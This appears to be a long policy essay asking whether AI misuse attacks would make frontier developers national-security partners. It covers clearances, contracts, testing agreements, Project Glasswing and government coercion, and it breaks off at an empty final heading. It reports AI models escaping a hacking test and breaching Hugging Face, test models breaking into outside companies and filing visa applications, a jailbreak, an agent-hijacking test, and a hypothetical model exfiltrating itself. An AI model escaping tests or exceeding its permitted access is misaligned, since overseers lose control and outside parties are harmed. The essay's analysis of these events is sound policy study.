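# Whether AI misuse attacks turn frontier developers into national-security partners

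## What would it mean for an attack to make AI developers national-security partners?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, find security flaws and answer questions in biology and chemistry, so hospitals, intelligence agencies and criminals can all use the same product. If outsiders used a model in a serious attack, some people who study AI governance expect that defense and intelligence agencies would work more closely with its developer because they would need its help, while others expect the developer to be blamed. The question is mainly an American one for now, since most of these developers are in the United States.

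Suppose a criminal group opens a few dozen accounts with one AI developer under false names. Over two weeks, it uses the company's model to write and debug software for an extortion attack on hospital networks, always in small pieces that look like ordinary programming. The attack shuts down emergency departments in three states, and patients die. Investigators trace part of the code to the accounts.

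The developer now holds records that nobody else has. Its staff can read what the attackers asked for, work out which hospitals they meant to hit next, close the accounts and give the FBI technical traces to search for. An unreleased model might find the flaw behind the attack and write a fix sooner than the hospitals could. These are all countermeasures, meaning anything that detects or blocks an attack or repairs its damage. Officials who depend on such help every day for a month may well want to keep it, and some of what they would tell the company in return is secret.

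The same records show that the model answered several thousand of the group's requests. Perhaps an automated monitor flagged one account on the third day and nobody followed up. Attention then turns to the company's safeguards, meaning the refusals, monitoring, account checks and access limits meant to prevent misuse. Lawyers for the patients' families want the records as much as the FBI does.

The known cases are smaller. *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* (Lazzaro, 2025) discusses the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to research explosives and possible targets. In 2025, Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude in an espionage campaign, which is a closer match to the hospital story.

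### Attack or accident?

A misuse attack is a deliberate attack in which people outside the developer use its model as a tool. A misalignment accident is harm from a model that acts in ways neither its developer nor its user intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two by whether the user has bad intent or the system itself knowingly does harm that the developer did not want. The paper has a separate category, mistakes, for harm that a system causes without realizing it. Here, "misalignment accident" covers mistakes too, because outsiders can rarely establish what a model knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control.

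Real events do not always fit a single category. Shah and colleagues expect many to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. The label for even a fairly simple event can change within days, as it did after the summer 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an unknown "actor" that had run a swarm of AI agents through its systems. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and had broken out of an internal hacking test. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, now saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record could not establish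 whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

That ended the talk of an outside attacker, and people began to argue about how far humans were responsible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that "there was no human in the loop" and that nobody had intended the harm. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea of a rogue machine. He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that switching off safeguards for the test was "a human decision". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called it a story about the company's "lack of responsibility". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks.

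By the definitions above, this was a misalignment accident, since no outsider used the models and nobody wanted the result. Cools and Khlaaf could still be right about who was at fault, because an accident can result from negligence. A developer can also take every reasonable precaution and still fail to stop a misuse attack. Anthropic also changed how it classified its models' break-ins at outside companies during tests. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and in September it judged the models' behavior misaligned.

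For five days, the Hugging Face breach looked like a crime by outsiders. This makes official reactions harder to interpret, because a senator or agency head who reacts in the first week of a crisis may be responding to an explanation that no longer holds by the second.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The hospital story depends on a hosted model, which runs on computers its developer controls and which customers reach over the internet. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), hosting lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and withdraw a bad model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. OpenAI cannot recall copies of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b,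 which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that after such a release developers can neither detect abuse nor trace it to a source. An open-weight developer therefore has no logs to bring to an agency and no accounts to close, though critics can still blame it for releasing the model.

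A developer that hosts its model may still lack useful records, because some customers have agreements under which it retains none of their data. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a researcher with posts at OpenAI and Harvard, treats such agreements as a problem once models can help create powerful weapons. It proposes that AI monitors read the data under strict limits, with no human access. Developers of hosted models are also not the only source of countermeasures. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack on its systems with hosted models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

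### The two predictions

A national-security partner is a company that defense or intelligence agencies rely on and share secrets with under lasting arrangements. Help that ends with an emergency does not qualify. The partnership prediction is that a serious misuse attack through a hosted model turns its developer into such a partner, or into a much closer one if it already was one. The blame prediction is that the attack lowers the developer's standing, meaning how much it is trusted. It helps to define in advance what would count as fulfilling each prediction, because a vague version of either could fit any outcome.

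| Evidence | If the partnership prediction is right | If the blame prediction is right | Time after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | Agency heads describe the developer as a partner or a fellow victim | Agency heads attribute the attack to its weak safeguards | 3 months |
| Contracts | Agencies sign new or larger contracts for countermeasures that outlast the emergency | Agencies cancel contracts, let them lapse or move the work to a rival | 12 months |
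| Access to secrets | More staff receive security clearances (permission to see classified information), and regular classified exchanges begin | Agencies withhold or withdraw clearances and brief other companies | 12 months |
| Legal exposure | Congress or the executive shields the developer from liability | Judges let lawsuits proceed, regulators impose penalties or Congress adds duties | 36 months |

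The time limits are judgment calls, but a year should be long enough for agencies to change course, though courts are slower. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a Defense Department deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and had fallen out with the department by the following February. Officials can easily praise a company and anyone can file a lawsuit, so a warm press conference or a new complaint is weak evidence. The partnership prediction requires changes in both contracts and the sharing of secrets. Both predictions could also fail. The attack could be in the news for a month, and a year later the developer's contracts and legal position could be about what they would have been anyway.

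Both could also come true, because agencies, legislators, courts and the public each have their own view of a company and want different things from it. The Hugging Face breach was an accident, but its aftermath gives some idea of how far these views can diverge. Hugging Face accepted a place in OpenAI's trusted access program, which gives selected users its models with fewer restrictions. The law professor Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that two representatives took one day to unveil an AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. She also quotes a security specialist who asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that contract disclaimers tend to hold up in court and that the law on such tests is untried. A patient in the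 hospital story would have signed no contract with the developer, which could make a claim easier to bring.

### Control without ownership

Much of the present debate goes back to Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who argued in 2024 that the US government would gradually gain control of frontier developers through many partial measures, without taking ownership. They called this soft nationalization. Others had forecast a new Manhattan Project, in which the state would bring all frontier research into one government program. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely because the industry had more than a trillion dollars of private funding, companies like Microsoft and Google were too big to take over, and American policymakers mostly believed in private competition. They listed thirteen groups of cheaper tools, including monitoring of daily operations, rules on who can be a customer, control over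 what researchers publish, security requirements and share purchases. They expected Washington to use these as its security worries grew, and to turn to full nationalization only as a last resort.

An early critic replied that the legal and financial obstacles look large only while officials regard AI as a normal technology. A government badly frightened of superintelligence would find a way around them and end up with nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. The authors answered that the government can control frontier AI without owning it. It mostly wants a say over particular things, such as cyber operations, weapons development and what reaches China, and can have that while leaving the commercial business largely alone. They also thought officials might need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers already were, and that Washington would try the smaller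 measures in the meantime.

This answer works well for a gradual rise in concern but less well for the week after the hospitals close, when those three to five years could shrink to days. In one of Cheng and Katzke's own scenarios, the government buys a biotech startup outright because its software makes extremely lethal viruses easy to design, although a startup is much easier to buy than Google. None of their three scenarios begins with a misuse attack. The essay about 2030 includes one as a step in a longer slide toward conflict. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack of significant but not catastrophic impact, the US government panics, and new models become available only to the developers and for national security. In that scenario, the companies keep their owners and agencies depend on them more than ever, but they lose their public market, so few shareholders would welcome the change.

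Soft nationalization can happen without partnership, because partnership requires some trust in both directions, while a government can tighten its control over a company it has stopped trusting. In June 2026, Klonick notes, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public availability. That same month, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Both examples support Cheng and Katzke, but only the reported NSA work looks like partnership.

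### Ties that were already growing

Neither of those events followed a catastrophic attack, which is the main difficulty in testing the partnership prediction. As early as 2023, a presidential order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day period in which agencies can examine a model before release, and The Cairo Review mentions reports that executives at several companies now feel they are expected to take part. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off the filters on the models it tests. If this trend continues, a developer that suffers a misuse attack in 2027 would probably have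 closer ties to the agencies in 2028 even without the attack.

Progress toward partnership has also been uneven. After Anthropic quarreled with the Pentagon, agencies had six months to stop using the company's products, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*. The dispute was about which military uses the company would permit. If a misuse attack had happened to occur a month earlier, the rupture would have looked like strong support for the blame prediction.

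A later contract therefore counts as evidence only if it departs from what was already under way. One check is to compare the developer whose model the attackers used with its rivals over the same months. If they all sign similar agreements, the attack probably did not single anyone out. That comparison fails if the attack frightens a government into working more closely with the whole industry at once. In that case, a better test is whether the pace of agreements jumped from the previous year, preferably with documents that cite the attack as the reason. Hearings, fines and lawsuits are mostly public, while the closest forms of partnership are classified, so a count of what outsiders can see will tend to overstate blame relative to partnership.

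## What do clearances, contracts and secrecy commit each side to?

Agencies form partnerships with AI developers through fairly ordinary arrangements, most of them older than the AI industry. They buy services, test models, exchange warnings about attacks, and clear people and buildings to handle secrets. Some agency staff also leave to work for the companies. These ties differ a lot in how tightly they bind a developer and how easily it can end them.

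### Clearances

To get a security clearance, a person needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a company already doing classified work. For most federal and contractor jobs, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then looks into the applicant's debts, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. Clearances come at three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and normally only US citizens can hold them. A foreign national with a rare skill may get a limited access authorization, which covers material up to Secret. Research teams at frontier developers include many foreign nationals, so a project that becomes classified can lose some of the people who know it best. The June 2026 export-control order had a similar effect without classification, since it barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models, as Froman notes in *Myths,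 Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and to get one it needs a sponsor with a contract in mind for it. Its senior executive, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must hold clearances themselves. The company must also disclose its foreign ties, including debts, directors, revenue and any foreign person who owns 5 percent or more of its shares. If the ties look serious, the company must deal with them before it can get the clearance. A board resolution may be enough for a modest stake, while a foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens. Several frontier developers have raised money from Gulf state funds, so these rules matter to them, although a small holding without a board seat should cause little trouble.

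In return, the company can learn things it otherwise never would, such as which foreign intelligence service is behind accounts it has banned. The agency can talk frankly to cleared employees, who sign a nondisclosure agreement with no end date and can go to prison for breaking it. Employees can resign at any time, and a company can give up its clearance by returning or destroying the classified material, but both must still keep what they learned secret. An agency can cut off access immediately, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), judges have left the merits of such decisions almost entirely to the executive branch.

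Secrecy also separates cleared employees from their uncleared colleagues. A cleared security chief might learn that foreign spies are targeting a particular model and be unable to tell the researchers who work on it why their access has changed. Uncleared directors would have to accept such measures without knowing the reasons, although they are still legally responsible for the business.

### Contracts and classified networks

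Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The department can spend far less than that. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are prototype agreements known as other transactions, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. They can lead directly to a production contract if the department held a competition for the first award. The money is modest for companies of this size, and the larger benefit may be a record of government work that other agencies will accept. The department gets engineers, models adapted to its needs and some say over the terms of use.

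Much of the sensitive work happens on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The developer or a cloud company installs a copy of the model on approved machines, and few people outside the government can then see what users ask it. The developer can't monitor use as it does on its public service, so it depends on any cleared staff it has there and on what the customer chooses to tell it. Its rules on acceptable use become contract terms, and it can hardly check whether the customer follows them. That may be one reason Anthropic and the Pentagon fought so hard over the wording.

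The government can end an ordinary federal contract whenever it wants. It pays for the work already done but not for the profit the company expected later, and the company has no matching right to leave. Under agreements called "other transactions", the two sides negotiate their own exit terms. Under either kind of agreement, software that officials use every day takes time to remove, which is why agencies were given six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Returning can be harder than leaving. In October 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, ruled out discussing Anthropic's return, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Outsiders can usually find out that a contract exists and how large it might become, but they rarely learn what the model does under it.

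### Testing agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release. The companies get free security testing from people who may know classified facts about weapons or foreign hackers. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The agency, in turn, learns early what the next generation of models can do. The agreements are voluntary, so either side can end them without a legal penalty. The company and the agency decide what to make public, and they seldom publish the full results.

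The executive order of June 2, 2026 put an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), in charge of a separate process. According to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the NSA leads work on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A voluntary examination period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives such a model to other "trusted partners", outside organizations that the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Under the order, none of this may be interpreted as a mandatory license.

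Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify, because the criteria are secret. A foreign developer's government may also object to the developer giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency. The firm advises clients to closely review the confidentiality and intellectual property terms before they opt in, because the order left those details to be negotiated.

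### Sharing warnings about attacks

A developer can see what attackers typed, and an agency may know who they are. Each piece of information is much more useful with the other, so information sharing is probably the tie that would matter first after a misuse attack. The executive order of June 2 also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get them repaired. Companies that take part get useful warnings, and the government learns of flaws before they become public.

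The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack, and exempts what they share from public-records requests. Companies must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. Ropes & Gray cautions that companies should make sure the statute covers what they share, and that a litigant might still subpoena data about vulnerabilities. Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies can't count on its protection being permanent.

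A company can leave simply by no longer sending reports, but it cannot take back what it has already sent. Its customers are worse off than either side, because a user whose conversation looked like part of an attack will probably never find out whether the developer passed it on or whether the suspicion was mistaken.

### Hiring from the intelligence services

OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin,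 2026) relays most of this from the Financial Times, which presented the CIA and internal-risk hires as defenses against foreign spies.

That explanation is plausible. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs, and few people outside the intelligence services have experience of catching them. Such hiring would make sense even for a company that didn't want to work for the government, so it is weak evidence of partnership. It does make later partnership easier, because former officials know whom to contact in government and can often regain a lapsed clearance faster than a newcomer can get a first one.

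When officials leave to join an AI developer, their agencies gain someone they know inside the company but lose scarce staff. A former official who becomes a board member or adviser can resign in a day but must keep the government's secrets for life. Federal ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled themselves, and senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Outsiders know which prominent officials have joined developers, but they cannot tell whether an official who expects to join one is already treating it leniently.

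### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

A more political agreement was added to these instruments on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. A developer should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duty, though its text allows for these measures to become law eventually. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,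 signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The dates came later, in early December, when the six companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce a timetable for technical controls, by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a first board committee review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for an outside auditor by signing an engagement letter.

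The Super Intelligence Force oversees all this from the government's side. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff. It has no budget or statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so any power it has comes from its members' other jobs. Ferguson, for instance, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their tests.

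On October 15 the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and the national cyber director look after the Accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Force's first case was an accident in which a test model of Anthropic's submitted visa applications. An intelligence chief heads the Force, so it could also become a channel for classified cooperation, but its public work so far has mostly been telling companies to control their own products.

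### Agreeing under threat

The leaders of the Force warned in October that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called their instruction to report and fix rogue behavior a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the companies. A few days later, Michael promised to use a range of executive powers against uncooperative developers, in an interview reported in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He cited the government's treatment of Anthropic in June as proof that it would act. By his account, officials found that someone had jailbroken an Anthropic model, the company refused to pull it back, and it was under export controls within two hours.

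In practice, voluntary and coerced cooperation differ in what happens to a developer that refuses. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing of the Accord but declined to sign, and the document contains no penalties. A developer that ends a testing agreement with CAISI loses some free testing. Anthropic, if Michael's account is right, refused and lost the right to serve its newest models to foreigners. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company had accepted additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Those safeguards may have been sensible, but Anthropic accepted them under pressure.

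Export controls suit this kind of pressure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual public-comment requirement and from the ordinary process for challenging agencies in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it may lose weeks of sales before a judge hears it. Michael is also the official who will receive developers' jailbreak reports. A developer that reports promptly gives him the kind of fact that, by his own account, led to the export controls on Anthropic, while a developer that reports late has already been warned. Either way, developers have a reason to consult their lawyers before calling the government, even though an early-warning system depends on prompt reports.

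There is a serious argument for Michael's position. Voluntary promises are less reliable when keeping them means losing money, and a developer with a dangerous model on the market will sometimes have strong commercial reasons to keep selling it. Congress has no binding federal standard for that situation, and a hearing takes weeks to arrange. But a threat made in a phone call leaves no order to appeal and no record for a committee to read. The Supreme Court did set some limits in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), holding unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike, though a demand to tighten a model's safeguards might well fall outside that rule. The licensing disclaimer in the June 2 executive order also helps, but only against claims that rest on that order, and Michael was talking about other powers.

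This makes the partnership prediction harder to test. A developer that signs a testing agreement in the week after such a threat will look to outsiders much like one that volunteered. A better sign of partnership is whether the agency shares its own intelligence with the developer, because it can make a frightened company hand over its logs but will only share intelligence with people it trusts.

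### What secrecy costs

Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them. Ropes & Gray notes that the NSA's threshold for covered models will go through none of these steps, and expects the voluntary framework to become a standard of care once enough companies join. A developer could then be judged by a rule it has never read. The NSA has good reason to keep the test itself secret, because publishing it would show foreign services which abilities worry the agency most and would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. But the NSA could publish how many models it has examined and how many crossed the threshold without helping anyone cheat.

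Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for the criteria, and the agency has its own inspector general. But the committees are small and do most of this work in closed session, and their members cannot discuss what they read with the outside experts who might spot a mistake. The Force is harder to oversee. Its leaders already appear before Congress because of their other posts, but a court might exempt its papers from the Freedom of Information Act because it advises the president and has no powers of its own. It has at least commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, which normally works under open-meeting rules, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

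The auditors due by December 31 are a limited check on secrecy, because the company picks and pays them and, under the Accord, their reports go to a committee of its board. An auditor without a clearance could not examine a model on a classified network. The audits could still be valuable for the public products that criminals use, since they would record an independent party's view of a company's safeguards before an attack.

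Smaller companies object for a different reason. Ropes & Gray suggest that early access for trusted partners may create a tiered market in which favored firms see the strongest models first. A start-up that wants classified work also needs a sponsor, and sponsors find it easier to deal with a company that already has cleared staff. The six signatories of the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) mentions a plan under which Clayton may let industry leaders found a self-regulatory organization. Officials can reply that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely while a software flaw is unpatched, and Anthropic limited its Project Glasswing to selected organizations for the same reason. That risk justifies giving some companies access a few weeks early, but it is a poor reason to let them write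 the standards for everyone else.

Finance has a model for doing this more openly. The Securities and Exchange Commission must generally approve the rules of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, after a public comment period. Clayton used to chair the commission, so he knows the arrangement well. The Force has no comparable legal power over an AI industry body, and only Congress could grant it.

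Agencies may also come to depend on suppliers they cannot easily replace. A small group of vetted companies is easier to guard against spies, which helps when foreign services are trying to place people inside them. But relying on so few is risky if one of them falls out with its customer, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in the same year that the NSA was reportedly using its Mythos model. The Pentagon reduced this risk by signing contracts with four developers in 2025, and the congressional committees that authorize its spending could require a second supplier for any important task. The Pentagon could also keep an open-weight model running on its own machines as a reserve. That model would probably be some months behind the best, but no supplier could withdraw it.

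## Why might an attack by outsiders bring developers closer to the agencies?

The case for the partnership prediction begins with what the agencies would need in the days after an attack. It has five steps:

1. Officials have an enemy other than the company, above all if the attackers work for a foreign state.
2. The developer holds evidence about the attackers that nobody else has.
3. It may also hold the best countermeasure, because its newest model is stronger than the one the attackers used.
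4. The agencies need both within days and cannot build their own in that time.
5. Each side can tell the other what it knows only under clearances and secrecy, and arrangements of that kind tend to outlast the emergency.

If all five hold, a lasting partnership is quite likely. But most of them hold only for some kinds of attack, and if one fails, the agencies may get only short-term help from a developer or turn to a different supplier.

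### Someone else to blame

Officials who warn about AI-enabled attacks already tend to describe the threat as coming from outside the AI industry. In June 2026 a body of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told governments and businesses that they had months, not years, to prepare. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the body warned of "malicious actors" and mentioned no particular AI company. On December 2, in a joint statement on the NSA website, three US cybersecurity offices named cybercriminals and foreign adversaries as the threat and called America's leading companies a source of "tremendous national pride and strength". Officials made these statements before anyone had died, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would say after an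 attack that closed hospitals.

A foreign state is the most convenient culprit for a developer, because intelligence agencies already have people working against that state and the developer can present itself as another of its victims. Anthropic was in roughly that position in 2025, after Chinese state hackers used Claude.

But even when the attackers are known, officials can condemn both them and the developer that made the attack easy, and often only the developer is within reach of an American subpoena. Sometimes nobody can identify the attackers. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail. Until investigators identify the attackers, the developer may be the only party involved whose name the public knows.

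### What the logs are worth

Besides the hospital attackers' prompts, the developer holds account records with payment methods, phone numbers and internet addresses that the group may have used elsewhere. Investigators can use timing to connect these records to the damage. If a user requested a particular piece of code on Tuesday night and the same code appeared on a hospital network on Thursday, investigators have a link that the code alone would not give them. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that people learn most about threats by watching them directly, and note that some large companies have built teams to do so.

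Attackers who download an open-weight model and run it themselves leave its developer none of this evidence. They have good reason to use open models, which are not far behind the best closed ones, as Generous and colleagues concede. A patient foreign intelligence service is probably the group most able to run its own model, so the most convenient culprit for the developer may also leave it the least evidence. The 2025 campaign shows, however, that capable states still use hosted models when these are better or easier.

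Zelikow and colleagues argue that if governments cannot stop dangerous abilities from spreading through open-weight models, they will have even more need of countermeasures, and therefore of a partnership with industry. That is reasonable, but it means the companies with the strongest models would benefit whether or not attackers had used their products.

To investigate an attack, an agency needs willing staff at the developer who know what to look for in several million lines of text and can recognize the same group when it opens new accounts the next week. A warrant is less useful for getting this kind of help. The FBI can use one to get records, but banks often hand over the records of criminal customers without becoming national-security partners. The agency needs the developer's staff for as long as the attackers keep coming back, so an attack that ends in one night gives the two sides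 little time to get used to each other.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began supplying countermeasures on a large scale in April 2026 without a catastrophe prompting it. In Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking skill, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, reports more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity found in the first month. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

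In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations after working for several weeks with its partners, software maintainers and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October the company had merged the project with a program for security professionals into a single program with three tiers of access.

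Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. The best public figures are for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's dashboard of this work (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on November 2. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about one in eight. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them new since early September.

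Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the gap between the two counts. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Both numbers understate the project's benefit because they leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may have made its tone harsher. Even so, 629 is small next to 5,087, and some of the reports were poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of them and had reviewed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

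In the hospital example, a developer might find the flaw in an afternoon, but the attack could still continue for weeks. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and every hospital would then have to install the patch. The most encouraging result in the May report came from a weaker model available to any business customer. Companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, faster than open-source volunteers, largely because they were repairing their own code. The owner's ability to make repairs seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the model, and an AI developer cannot supply that ability from outside.

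Glasswing is also mostly an arrangement between private companies. It shows that a developer can be a useful supplier of defense, but without an agency contract or a regular exchange of secrets, it offers little support for the prediction that attacks will turn developers into national-security partners.

### Other places to get help

In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect that public institutions would match private companies in capital, staff or know-how in the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up well for building frontier models. An agency that started training its own model on the day of the attack would not have it ready in time to help the hospitals.

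The government could turn to someone else for help, though. Incident-response firms have cleaned up after major hacks for decades, and some already have cleared staff. Anthropic itself relies on six outside security firms to check what its models find. The FBI and the NSA have their own analysts, who could work with any good model they can get. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic has not released the details behind its results. British government testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of their simulated multistep attacks, so it probably had a lead in that kind of work in the spring. But such leads are short, and Anthropic itself expected in May that many companies would soon have equally capable models.

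A rival developer is the most serious substitute. If the attackers misused Claude, an agency could ask Google or OpenAI to find the flaw and write the fix. It would probably turn to whichever model already runs on its classified network, because approving a new supplier would take longer than the emergency lasted. The developer whose model was misused would still have one advantage, since only its staff can explain how the group got past its safeguards and spot the group's next accounts. That help is much less useful once the attackers are no longer active, so the lasting contract could easily go to a competitor uninvolved in the attack.

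### The cryptography disclosure

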